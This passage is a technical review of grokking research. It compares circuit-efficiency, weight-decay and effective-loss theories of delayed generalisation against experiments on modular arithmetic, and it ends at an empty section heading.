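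Ungrokking is a special case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill as it learns something new. In ungrokking, the network has nothing new to learn, because the experimenters only remove training examples. Rohin Shah, who shared first authorship with Varma, has argued that this counts against several rival theories. If grokking happens because a network finds a good internal representation of the numbers, a network that already has one should keep it. Another theory is that training wanders randomly among solutions that fit the training set until it reaches one that generalises. If training could wander away again, grokked networks should also lose the rule on an unchanged dataset, which Shah said did not happen even in very long runs. If it could not, removing data should have no effect. In his view, theories based on sudden spikes in the loss make no prediction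 either way.

Near the critical size, under the theory, either one circuit can dominate or the network can settle on a mixture and generalise only partly. Varma and colleagues call this partial generalisation semi-grokking. They looked for it with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples, about 12–16% of the table and somewhat above their estimate of the typical critical size. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or passed through several plateaus, before generalising fully.

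In one run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for 10 million more. The norm then dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had found a more efficient generalising circuit that took longer to learn. They also expect that many of the semi-grokked runs would have generalised fully with more training. Semi-grokking is therefore weaker evidence than ungrokking, because a long plateau could reflect either two evenly matched circuits or a network still moving very slowly towards full generalisation.

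The two experiments also give different critical sizes. Networks that had grokked on the full table fell to about 70% accuracy when their training data was cut to 800–1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 examples to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. They also found that on small datasets, networks starting from grokked weights reached a lower training loss than those starting from random weights. Training from scratch was therefore missing better solutions, so the theory's ranking of solutions is not enough to predict which one such a run will reach.

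### Why the theory gives no time to grok

Varma told Filan that the theory mostly describes the steady state at the end of training and confirmed that it does not predict the dataset size at which ungrokking begins.

The theory does suggest a reason for the delay to grow as data is removed, though Varma and colleagues do not derive it. Suppose both circuits in the simulation have strength w, and training shifts a small amount δ from the memorising circuit to the generalising one. The cross-entropy stays the same, and the penalty falls by about

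(α/κ) · w^(2/κ−1) · (P_M² − P_G²) · δ

As the dataset size D falls towards the critical size D_crit, P_M approaches P_G and this gain shrinks to zero. If P_M² − P_G² is roughly proportional to D − D_crit, and the speed of the shift is proportional to the gain, the time to grok should grow as 1/(D − D_crit), diverging at D_crit.

That growth is too small to match some of the measured curves. If the critical size is 12% of the table, cutting the training fraction from 30% to 25% would multiply the time to grok by 18/13, or about 1.4. Critical sizes from 7% to 16%, a range that covers the estimates from both experiments, give factors from 1.3 to 1.6. Notsawo and colleagues' fit for addition modulo 97 gives 3.3, and Power and colleagues measured an even steeper rise on S5. The inference is closer to Kataria's fit for perceptrons, which gives 1.45 when extended to 25%.

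Varma and colleagues note that the critical size is "significantly smaller" than the smallest dataset on which anyone had demonstrated grokking. A slowdown caused by nearly equal efficiencies should be strongest just above the critical size, but the time to grok is already rising steeply well above it. Also, in the simulation, where κ = 1.2, the first units of strength add almost nothing to the weight decay penalty. Training therefore still favours strengthening a nearly absent generalising circuit when the two efficiencies are equal, and stops doing so only once the circuits have similar strengths. Equal efficiencies could therefore better explain why a network stalls at middling accuracy than why it takes so long to start generalising.

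Attempts to draw quantitative predictions from the theory have also failed. Shah said that those the team tried "fell pretty flat". The team had expected the norm and logits of real circuits to follow the power law set by κ in the simulation, but nearly all their evidence seemed to contradict it. Shah allowed that they might have mishandled a confounding factor. For example, networks trained on random answers may differ from the memorising circuits in networks that grok. Without a reliable relation between norm and logits, no one can calculate how the gain from switching circuits changes with the dataset.

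Varma later proposed using measured efficiencies instead, to predict the gap between performance on training and unseen examples. If logits grow slowly enough with the norm, the best solution keeps some memorisation even on large datasets, which should leave a small gap. He told Filan that this gap exists and that it should be possible to predict its size for any amount of data. But this prediction would also be about the end of training, not the time to grok.

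### Measuring the speeds that the theory leaves out

Equal learning speeds removed the delay in the simulation, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, by Yiding Song and Hanming Ye, reports a similar effect in real transformers. Song and Ye trained networks of different widths on half the table for modular division, using ten primes from 97 to 139 and ten seeds for each setting. They estimated how fast each network memorises by timing it on random answers containing as much information as the real training set would if it followed no rule. They then compared this with the time the same network took to generalise on the real task.

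Small networks generalised faster than they could memorise random answers, and showed no delay. Some of these networks had enough capacity to memorise the training set, so capacity alone does not decide whether a network groks. As networks grew, memorisation sped up more than generalisation did, and beyond a certain size it was faster. Across the ten primes, this crossover size had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began in all ten seeds. Grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than the crossover size.

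Song and Ye then extended their fitted curves to larger primes. The curves predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. They found exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The result supports the idea that grokking depends on memorisation being faster than generalisation, whichever circuit is more efficient. It does not explain why the time to grok rises steeply as the training fraction falls, since the main experiments kept that fraction at one half. The measured time to generalise may also include some memorisation, because *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* has no way of measuring generalisation on its own.

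*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* extends the efficiency theory to networks of different widths. For addition modulo 113, it puts the critical dataset size at about 3,000 examples for a network of width 64, and reports that a network of width 32 needs 4,000 for similar accuracy. These figures are based on final accuracy rather than measured efficiency. The paper also finds semi-grokking at width 64 between 2,000 and 3,000 examples. That range is based on accuracy averaged over 11 seeds, which can be middling when some runs generalise fully and others not at all, though the paper does show a single semi-grokked run at width 32.

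Another experiment in the same paper suggests that networks face limits other than parameter norm. The researchers mixed 3,000 addition problems with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction problems that had random answers. To generalise on addition, a network then had to be about 1,570 times larger than one trained on addition alone. In the simulation, where circuits are independent, storing unrelated facts would not change the relative parameter norms of the two ways to add. In a real network, those facts may take up capacity that the addition rule needs. Varma and colleagues list capacity and interference between circuits among the constraints their theory leaves out.

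### Generalising below a supposed threshold

A network can also generalise from less data if another network helps to train it. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) used knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher's output probabilities. Their teacher was a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113 after training on 35% of the table. The student learned the same operation modulo 107.

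The student did not generalise within 30,000 steps when trained on 20% of its table without a teacher, with or without weight decay. With the teacher, it generalised quickly even without weight decay, though weight decay improved the result. In a related experiment, a network that had grokked modulo 113 continued training modulo 107. It quickly generalised to the new modulus but lost the old one unless distillation preserved it.

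Singh and colleagues describe this as grokking below the critical threshold, which they place at about 25% of the table. They cite Varma and colleagues for the figure, but 25% is where Singh and colleagues' own networks stopped generalising within 15,000 to 30,000 steps, not where the two kinds of circuit are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained a network on 12% of the table without a teacher, and it reached 100% accuracy after about 18 million epochs, some 600 times the longest training in *When Data Falls Short*. The modulus and the loss function differ, but the comparison suggests that a network can learn from 20% of the table, though not within 30,000 steps.

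Distillation may therefore shorten the delay without crossing any threshold, or it could lower the threshold. A teacher supplies a full set of probabilities for each example, which may be harder to memorise than a single answer, so the generalising circuit could become the more efficient one at a smaller dataset size. Singh and colleagues did not measure either circuit's efficiency, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

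### Grokking without weight decay

The most serious objection to the efficiency account is still that networks can grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues reply that this does not refute their explanation, because another effect may also favour generalising circuits, such as gradient descent's built-in bias towards certain solutions even without an explicit penalty. If the speed of the transition depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay, reducing the decay would lengthen the delay without making it infinite. This fits the observation that networks grok more slowly with weaker decay, but the reply leaves the second effect unidentified and unmeasured.

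Varma agreed with Filan that if some other kind of efficiency drives grokking without weight decay, a network that grokked that way should still ungrok when its dataset becomes small enough. An experimenter testing this would have to show that removing data caused the loss of generalisation. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that without weight decay, networks can also stop generalising after very long training on the original dataset. That finding also weakens Shah's argument against random wandering, at least for training without weight decay, since he relied on grokked networks staying stable when their data did not change.

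In other experiments, the parameter norm rises as networks generalise. Singh and colleagues saw this in student networks trained without weight decay, and argue that a falling norm is therefore unnecessary. According to *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), Kumar and colleagues also found a rising norm on modular addition without weight decay. Golechha reported the same for image and film-review data, according to *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), and concluded that the norm is correlated with grokking but does not cause it.

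These results show that grokking does not require the norm to fall. Efficiency could still play a role, because the logits and the norm can both rise while a network moves to a more efficient circuit. Testing this would require measuring the logits too, as Varma and colleagues did for networks with weight decay. With weight decay, the norm tends to fall. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* found that it decreased during grokking in networks of width 64, but rose during generalisation in networks of width 8, which were too small to memorise the whole training set.

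Some later evidence favours the weight-decay account. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), transformers with weights restricted to two or three values grokked modular addition with weight decay but not without it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares rules for updating a network's weights. Networks grokked modular addition with standard backpropagation, which computes the exact gradient of the loss. With feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random connections, they fitted the training set but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. A rule that keeps only the sign of each gradient failed in the same way.

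The explanation in *Grokking Can Be Steered* is that the weights can change slightly in some directions without affecting the training answers. Weight decay normally shrinks the weights along these directions, but an update rule that does not follow the gradient of the loss can keep them large. Across nine configurations with three seeds each, the amount of weight left in these directions at the end of training separated the networks that had grokked from those that had not. This supports the idea that weight decay helps by removing weight that isn't needed to fit the training set. But the paper measured that weight only after the outcome was settled, and the comparison does not show that the removed weight belonged to a less efficient memorising circuit.

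It is also unclear whether a smaller norm helps a network to generalise, or whether finding the rule lets the network shrink its weights without losing accuracy, a question raised in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025). In the paper's experiments, researchers periodically rescaled the weights to their original norm, which weakens the effect of weight decay. The networks still generalised quickly with every seed, whereas networks whose norm could vary needed strong weight decay to do so as reliably. The paper attributes this to the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. Efficiency could still matter in these networks, since a more efficient circuit produces larger logits at a fixed norm. But if the effective learning rate determines how quickly a network generalises, weight decay can shorten the delay by shrinking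 the weights, which makes each update relatively larger, whichever circuit it favours.

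## How weight decay sets the length of the delay

Weight decay shrinks weights at a known rate, so it can be used to calculate the delay, which the efficiency theory leaves out. Several papers argue that a network drifts towards smaller weights after fitting its training set, and generalises once its parameter norm has fallen far enough. On this account, the delay is the time the norm takes to fall that far.

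### The L and the U

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, reached this idea by measuring how a network's loss depends on the norm of its weights. They held the norm fixed by rescaling the weights after every step, trained the network until it converged, and recorded the training and test losses for a range of norms. The training loss is L-shaped when plotted against the norm, high for very small norms and close to zero for all larger ones. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point near a critical norm, w_c. Above w_c, a network can fit its training examples without generalising.

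A network that starts well above w_c soon finds such a solution. The gradient of the training loss is almost zero there, so weight decay becomes the main influence on the weights and slowly lowers their norm towards w_c. A network that starts below w_c should show no delay.

Liu and colleagues checked this on a small network trained to imitate another network of the same shape from 100 examples. With starting weights twice the usual size, the time to fit the examples did not depend on weight decay, but the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it, and without weight decay the network never generalised. With starting weights half the usual size, the network generalised quickly at every weight decay setting. Large starting weights also delayed generalisation on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules. The molecule runs had no weight decay, so something else must have lowered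 their test loss.

Modular addition needs no such adjustment. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, the weight norm rose during memorisation and then fell below its starting value as the network generalised. When Liu and colleagues started a network with smaller weights and held its weight norm constant, the delay almost disappeared.

### The simplest law

Write η for the learning rate and λ for the strength of weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call α. If the gradient of the training loss is negligible after memorisation, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. After n steps the norm has shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηλ)^n, or about e^(−ηλn). If the network generalises when its norm reaches ‖θ_grok‖,

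delay = ln(‖θ_mem‖ / ‖θ_grok‖) / (ηλ)

where ‖θ_mem‖ is the norm at memorisation. Most of the later papers use the squared norm, V = ‖θ‖². Its logarithm falls twice as fast and has twice as far to fall, so the delay is the same:

delay = ln(V_mem / V_grok) / (2ηλ)

With a learning rate of η = 0.001 and a weight decay of λ = 1, the weight norm takes about 1,100 steps to fall to a third of its value. Halving the weight decay doubles that time. Doubling the starting norm adds only about 700 steps, because the time depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the starting norm to the final norm.

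Liu and colleagues trained networks on 30% of the addition table modulo 113 and found that the time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude. Each seed followed this pattern, though some were consistently slower than others. The result supports the ηλ in the formula. It provides little evidence about the logarithm, since any process that weight decay drives would slow down in the same way.

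### Tests of the logarithm

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, put the logarithmic law on a more formal footing, with upper and lower bounds on the delay, and tested it in 293 runs. Most of these trained a one-layer transformer on half the table for modular addition. Their sweep over weight decay used addition modulo 97 and ten seeds per setting:

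| Weight decay λ | Runs that grokked | Mean time to grok | V at memorisation | V after grokking | Log ratio | Delay × λ ÷ log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 (no grokking) | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 1.94 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 | 2.37 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 | 2.40 | 447 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 | 2.28 | 434 |
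| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 | about 0 | – |

Under the simplest law, the last column should equal 1/(2η), which is 500 here. It ranges from 434 to 625, so the law is right to within about a quarter over a tenfold range of weight decay. The law does worse at the weakest and strongest decay. Truong and colleagues conclude that decay of 0.01 is too weak to create a gap between the two norms, but they stopped those runs at 15,000 steps, and with a log ratio near 2 the law predicts a delay of about 100,000 steps. At a decay of 2 there was no gap between the norms, yet three networks grokked after more than 40,000 steps on average.

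Their other sweeps fit the logarithm less well than the paper suggests. As the modulus rose from 53 to 127, the mean delay fell by a factor of 3.6, while the log ratio fell by a factor of only 1.7. The delay for multiplication modulo 97 was about 3.5 times the delay for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to multiplication's larger log ratio, but that ratio was only about 1.2 times as large. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 20 made the time to grok about 120 times longer. In each case, something besides the norm ratio and the nominal decay rate changed the delay.

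The same group then tried to predict the delay before it happens. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), Truong, Truong and colleagues write the law as

delay = ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

where V* is the squared norm at which networks generalise and κ corrects for AdamW, whose updates do not vanish after memorisation. They estimated V* and κ from one combination of settings and predicted the delay in 26 other runs, which differed in learning rate and weight decay. The delays varied 41-fold, and the predictions were wrong by 17.7% on average. That is about as good as a prediction could be, since runs with identical settings differed by about 20%.

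Much of that 41-fold range must come from the factor ηλ, which the experimenters set. Over 46 runs that also varied the architecture and the modulus, the average error rose to 23.3%, and at modulus 53 it was 67%. In a separate regression, the delay scaled with the log ratio to the power −0.91, where the law requires +1. The regression doesn't support the logarithm, but it is only weak evidence against it because it explained just 8% of the variation.

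The two papers also report different rates of decline in the norm. The first-passage paper puts κ at 0.24 for a one-layer transformer, which means the norm falls at about a quarter of the rate that weight decay alone would produce. The norm-separation paper reports a rate 1.41 times the nominal one, but it compares the shrinkage of the squared norm with ηλ instead of 2ηλ. Compared with 2ηλ, its rate is about 0.7 times the nominal one. Part of the remaining difference may come from how the papers fit the decline. The norm-separation paper fits a curve that allows the norm to level off, whereas the first-passage paper fits a straight line to the logarithm of V, which makes the decline look slower when the norm is levelling off.

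### What happens when the norm cannot fall

Norm and delay could be correlated even if the norm had no effect on the delay, so Truong and colleagues intervened at the moment of memorisation. All three networks that they left unchanged grokked. None of the three whose norm they froze did, nor did any of the three whose weight decay they switched off. They also multiplied the weights of three networks by 0.9, which did not clearly change the delay. With their estimates of V_mem and V*, the law predicts that this would shorten the delay by about an eighth, but three runs could only have revealed a change of at least around 30%.

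They conclude that a falling norm is necessary but not sufficient for grokking. The weights also have to turn away from the direction they had at memorisation, by about 47° in their main setting. The six networks that failed to grok had turned by only 10–13°. In the networks that grokked, the norm settled about four times faster than the direction, so the turning may account for most of the delay.

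Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, held the norm at a range of values instead of freezing it where memorisation had left it. After each step, Truong rescaled the weights to a chosen multiple of the norm at which an unconstrained network grokked. The networks were two-layer perceptrons, trained on 40% of the table for modular addition with five moduli and 12 seeds per setting. These networks did grok, but the time to grok rose exponentially with the held norm. At modulus 59, raising the norm by 15% lengthened the median time from 3,675 steps to 12,600. A power law would need an exponent of about 9 to match that increase. The exponential fitted better than a power law at four of the five moduli, with a near tie at modulus 43.

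Rescaling the weights at every step might itself disturb training. To rule this out, Truong saved networks after memorisation and continued training each one with the norm held either at its current value or 15% higher. Both versions were rescaled in the same way, but the higher norm made grokking take about 3.3 times as long.

### A gate or a speed control

A high weight norm could delay generalisation in two ways. It could prevent the network from generalising until the norm falls to some threshold, or it could only make generalisation slower. The norm-separation paper takes the first view and includes a theorem that delayed generalisation can occur only if the norm is higher at memorisation than afterwards. The theorem covers only training with weight decay and relies on assumptions about how the norm shrinks. Extending it to training without weight decay would conflict with the runs in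 which the norm rose during grokking.

Either a gate or a strong enough speed control could explain the result from the frozen networks. In the first-passage experiments, the norm was about 109 at memorisation and about 50 at the threshold, so the frozen networks were held at roughly 2.2 times the norm they needed to reach. Extending Truong's exponential for modulus 97 to that ratio gives a time to grok of more than 2 million steps. This is a long extrapolation, to a different architecture and far beyond the 15% that the fit covers, and in earlier experiments with the same clamp, the growth slowed at norms 30% above the usual one. At 30% above, no network had grokked by step 20,000 but most had by step 30,000, so stopping at step 20,000 would have made a speed control look like a gate.

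A model can still generalise when its weight norm is frozen at a low value. Liu and colleagues almost removed the delay this way, and *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) lists clamping the norm among the known methods of speeding up grokking. Together with Truong's results, this evidence supports describing the norm as controlling how quickly a model generalises, rather than whether it does, within the range of norms tested. These results don't establish whether a much higher norm would block generalisation altogether.

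Truong then found that the size of the logits controls the delay more directly than the norm does. Larger weights produce larger logits, and once the logits are large, softmax gives nearly all the probability to the right training answer, so the training examples provide little further signal. To shrink the logits without shrinking the weights, Truong divided the logits by a fixed number, called a temperature, before calculating the loss. With the norm still 15% too high, a temperature that restored the logits to their usual size removed 83% of the added delay at modulus 59 and 89% at modulus 97. The time needed to fit the training set barely changed.

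The result depends on the loss function. Mean squared error fixes the size of the logits because it penalises the distance between each output and a target number. Under that loss, raising the norm by 15% still made grokking take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long, for reasons Truong does not identify.

### A clock that can be solved exactly

In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derives a logarithmic law for models simple enough to solve. Each model's output is a weighted sum of fixed features, the loss is squared error, and training uses gradient descent with momentum, which carries a fraction β of each update into the next.

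As in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the directions that matter are those in which the weights can change without affecting the training answers. Some of these still alter predictions on unseen inputs, and Kim calls them the grokking subspace. Only weight decay acts along them. If q_k is the distance from the final solution in one such direction at step k, then

q_(k+1) = (1 + β − ηλ)·q_k − β·q_(k−1)

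Substituting q_k = ρ^k turns this into a quadratic equation for ρ. For weak decay its larger root is about 1 − ηλ/(1 − β), so the distance shrinks by that factor at each step. The number of steps until it falls from its starting value A to a small value ε is

k ≈ (1 − β)/(ηλ) · ln(A/ε)

Kim's law therefore depends on distance in the directions that matter for generalisation, not on the total norm. In an experiment on modular addition, the delay was proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ) raised to the power 1.01, almost exactly the predicted 1. However, the features of a real network change during training, and Kim reports that this measurably affects the result. The theory also does not explain why test accuracy jumps so abruptly.

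Kim states that the theory gives no quantitative law for dataset size. The number of examples affects how many directions the training set leaves free, how far the network starts from the final solution along them, and whether that solution generalises, but not the rate at which the distance shrinks.

The starting distance can explain little of the increase in delay. If the number of training examples falls from 30% to 25% of the number of weights, the share of free directions rises from 70% to 75%. For random starting weights, the typical distance along those directions then grows by about 3.5%, which adds 0.035 to the logarithm. The change in the final solution may matter more, since that solution stops generalising if the examples no longer determine the rule. But that would make the network fail to generalise, whereas in the experiments it still succeeds, only more and more slowly.

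### Can the norm explain the effect of dataset size?

The logarithm causes the same difficulty for real networks. In the norm-separation sweep, the log ratio at a weight decay of 1 is 2.28, so V falls by a factor of about 10. On S5, the time to grok grew by a factor of five to eight as the training fraction fell from 30% to 25%. For the norm ratio alone to lengthen a delay that much, the log ratio would have to rise to between 11.4 and 18.2, so V would have to fall by a factor of between 90,000 and 80 million. If V still ended at 266, it would have to start at 24 million or more, but the largest value at memorisation in the sweep was 14,808.

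Kataria's much smaller rise, by a factor of 1.45, would need a log ratio of only 3.3, so V would have to fall by a factor of 27. The law could fit that if removing data changed the norms in the right direction, but there is little sign that it does. Varma and colleagues found that memorising fewer examples takes a smaller norm, which would shorten the delay. The norm at which networks generalise seems hardly to change. The earlier clamp experiments included unconstrained runs at several training fractions, and in those runs this norm varied by only 1–2% for each modulus.

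No one has directly tested any of the delay laws against the training fraction. The norm-separation runs on addition all used half the table, and Truong always used 40%. The first-passage experiments varied the learning rate, weight decay, modulus, architecture and task. Varying the modulus at a fixed fraction changes the number of examples, from about 1,400 at modulus 53 to 8,100 at modulus 127 in the norm-separation sweep. The delay was longer with fewer examples, as expected, but the log ratio accounted for less than half of the change in delay on a logarithmic scale. The modulus also changes the task and the size of the network, so varying it is only a rough substitute for removing data.

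The law might still produce a steep rise if the norm levels off just below the threshold. Weight decay cannot shrink the weights for ever, because at some value V_∞ the other updates push back equally hard. Truong and colleagues allow for this by replacing the log ratio with

ln((V_mem − V_∞) / (V_grok − V_∞))

The delay grows without limit as V_∞ approaches V_grok, but very slowly. With V_mem = 2,648 and V_grok = 266, V_∞ must come within about 25 of V_grok to make the delay twice as long as it would be with no floor, and within 0.03 to make it five times as long. Differences between seeds are far larger than 0.03, so in practice networks would either grok after a moderately longer delay or never reach the threshold. The angle in the first-passage theory has the same limitation if it also approaches its final value exponentially.

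The remaining factor is the rate, κ, which would have to fall from 0.24 to about 0.05 to make the delay five times longer. In the first-passage experiments, κ ranged from 0.19 to 0.32 across moduli, with no consistent trend. Nobody has reported how it changes with the training fraction.

### How data could slow the drift

*Omnigrok* does describe a mechanism by which data changes the rate. Liu and colleagues studied a toy network for ordinary addition that learns where to place each number as well as how to add. They described the network's state by the logarithm of its norm and by how disordered the numbers are, from evenly spaced along a line to randomly scattered. Test loss is low only when the numbers are well ordered.

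After memorisation, weight decay lowers the norm at a speed of ηλ and leaves the disorder unchanged. Eventually the network reaches a boundary beyond which its weights would be too small to fit the training set. It then slides along the boundary, where smaller weights require better-ordered numbers. If the boundary makes an angle θ with the direction in which weight decay pushes, only part of the push acts along it, and the speed drops to ηλ·cos θ. The total time is

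t = (L + h·tan θ) / (ηλ)

where L is the distance to cover in log norm and h is the amount of disorder to remove.

The boundary is steeper with less data. Liu and colleagues drew it for training sets of 25, 35, 45 and 55 sums. It led to the generalising solution with 55 sums and, more steeply, with 45, but not with 35 or 25. Since tan θ grows without limit as θ approaches 90°, a steeper boundary can lengthen the delay much more than a logarithm can. If L and h were equal, raising θ from 45° to about 84° would make the delay five times as long, and raising it to about 86° would make it eight times as long. But Liu and colleagues did not derive how θ depends on the number of examples, so the formula gives the direction of the effect and a possible threshold, but not the shape of the curve. They also did not measure such an angle in a transformer trained on modular addition.

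The steep law for norms held fixed suggests another possible explanation. In Truong's fits, a norm 20–35% higher makes grokking take five to eight times as long. The norm itself is unlikely to be the cause, because it varied little with the training fraction at the point of grokking, but the size of the logits could be. Memorising is more efficient with fewer examples, so removing data could enlarge the logits and lengthen the delay without changing the norm. Across Truong's temperature settings, a 1.6-fold change in logit size went with a more than 3.4-fold change in the time to grok, so logits about twice as large might account for a rise of five to eight times.

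This explanation is untested, and it could apply only to cross-entropy loss. An experimenter could check it by training networks on 25% and 30% of the table and choosing temperatures that give both the same logit size after memorisation. If large logits cause the steep rise, most of the difference in time to grok should disappear.

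## When the training examples barely determine the rule

The toy network in *Omnigrok* had to put its numbers in order before it could generalise. An earlier paper from the same group, *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022), studied how many training examples are needed to force that order and how quickly it forms. Its theory directly links the amount of data to the time to grok. Removing each example leaves fewer constraints on the numbers, and with too few examples the constraints no longer determine the order.

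### How examples put the numbers in order

The model learns to add two numbers from 0 to p − 1, without taking a remainder. It stores a vector E_k for each number k, adds the vectors of the two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that outputs the answer. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, so the addition table has p(p+1)/2 entries, or 55 for p = 10.

Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, which both equal 14. If the decoder gets both right, and never gives the same output for two different totals, then the two totals must be equal:

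E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8

Liu and colleagues call this a parallelogram, because the four vectors are the corners of one. Such relations allow the model to generalise. If other examples have already forced this relation, a model trained on 6 + 8 but not on 5 + 9 will still get 5 + 9 right. Enough relations force the vectors into the form E_k = a + k·b, which spaces the numbers evenly along a line.

To describe how the vectors move, the theory replaces the real training loss with a simpler "effective loss", the average squared error in the relations that the training set implies:

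ℓ_eff = 1/(Z_0·|P|) · Σ |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|²

The sum runs over the set P of relations, |P| is their number, and Z_0 is the sum of the squared lengths of the vectors, which stays constant. Liu and colleagues assume that the vectors follow the gradient of this loss downhill. Every pattern of misplaced numbers then shrinks exponentially at its own rate λ, an eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. Two of these rates are always zero, because shifting all the numbers together or stretching the line breaks no relation. The third smallest, λ_3, belongs to the slowest pattern that has to disappear, so

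time to grok ≈ 1/λ_3

or 1/(ηλ_3) steps at learning rate η. If λ_3 is also zero, the training set leaves some misplacement uncorrected, however long training lasts.

### Adding the numbers 0 to 3

With p = 4 the table has ten entries. Four of them (0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 3 + 3) have a sum that no other entry shares, so they imply no relation. The other six form three pairs:

- 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 give E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1.
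- 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 give E_1 + E_3 = 2E_2.
- 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 give E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2.

Adding the first two relations gives the third, so any two of them are enough to put the four numbers in order, but some pairs do this faster than others. If we leave out a common factor of 2/Z_0 and average over the distinct relations present, λ_3 is 2 with all three relations, about 1.38 with the third and either of the others, 1 with only the first two, and 0 with a single relation.

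The third relation adds no new information, but it makes the slowest pattern shrink faster. In that pattern, 0 and 3 are too high and 1 and 2 are too low, all by the same amount. This distortion causes twice as much error in the third relation as in either of the first two, so it takes twice as long to shrink without the third relation.

Counting every possible training set shows how the rate depends on the number of examples:

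| Training examples | Possible training sets | λ_3 = 2 | λ_3 ≈ 1.38 | λ_3 = 1 | λ_3 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 45 | 6 | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| 7 | 120 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 68 |
| 6 | 210 | 1 | 28 | 14 | 167 |
| 5 | 252 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 234 |

Training sets of the same size can give very different results. With seven examples, the network learns as fast as it does from the full table on 4 of the 120 sets, learns more slowly on 48, and never puts the numbers in order on 68. As the number of examples falls from ten to five, the share of sets that succeed drops from 100% to 7%, while the average of 1/λ_3 among those that succeed rises by only 63%. In a table this small, removing data affects whether the network can find the rule much more than how long it takes.

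### Where the 40% threshold comes from

For p = 10, Liu and colleagues calculated how often a random training set determines the line uniquely. The probability rises sharply when the training set covers around 40% of the table. Below that, λ_3 is usually zero. Above it, the average λ_3 grows with the amount of data, so the predicted time to grok falls.

A simple count of relations gives nearly the same threshold. If m training examples share a sum, they supply m − 1 independent relations, so the total for a training set is the number of examples minus the number of different sums among them. Fixing p numbers up to a shift and a stretch takes p − 2 independent relations, which is 8 here. A random set of 22 examples, or 40% of the table, covers 13.7 of the 19 possible sums on average, which leaves 8.3 relations. With 21 examples the average is 7.7. More examples may be needed, because relations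 from different sums can overlap.

A well-chosen training set can determine the whole line with fewer examples than a random one. For p = 6, Liu and colleagues list 8 examples, out of 21, that are sufficient. The list includes 2 + 4 twice, so 7 distinct examples are enough.

Liu and colleagues then trained networks on the p = 10 table and counted the steps until the vectors satisfied more than 95% of the relations that addition allows. The median number of steps rose abruptly near a training fraction of 40%, as predicted, and fell as the training set grew. The vectors' paths also resembled the predicted ones, and settled after about 3/(ηλ_3) steps. Liu and colleagues call the agreement qualitative, and suggest that the remaining differences arise because the effective loss leaves out the decoder.

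This test favours the theory in several ways. The experimenters built vector addition into the network, so it only had to learn where to place the numbers. They also measured how well ordered the vectors were instead of accuracy on unseen sums. The two measures agreed well when the vectors were one-dimensional. They can disagree when the vectors have more dimensions, because a network can generalise from one well-ordered dimension and ignore the others. Even in the simple setting, trained networks usually satisfied fewer relations than their training sets implied.

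The threshold also depends on the task. For S3, the group of the six ways to rearrange three objects, it was about 50% of the 36-entry table. Liu and colleagues show that when the order of two rearrangements matters, as it does in S3, deriving a new relation takes three known ones instead of two. This might help explain why S5 needs so much data, but they did not calculate λ_3 for S5.

Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, estimate a threshold from information instead. Their networks learn whether a relation such as "equal modulo 3" or "less than" holds between two of 30 elements. If b is the number of bits needed to specify the relation, and each random example reveals one of those bits, the fraction of the N = 900 pairs needed to reveal a share α of the bits is

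r_c = (1/N) · log(1 − α) / log(1 − 1/b)

For α = 90%, this gives about 12% for "equal modulo 3", which takes about 48 bits, and 27% for "less than", which takes about 108 bits. The accuracy of trained networks roughly followed the theory's curves but rose slightly later. Baek and colleagues attribute part of the gap to repeated information in the examples, and part to the network having to learn the type of relation. Their formula does not include training time, and they note that generalisation may come much later than fitting.

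### What happens in larger tables

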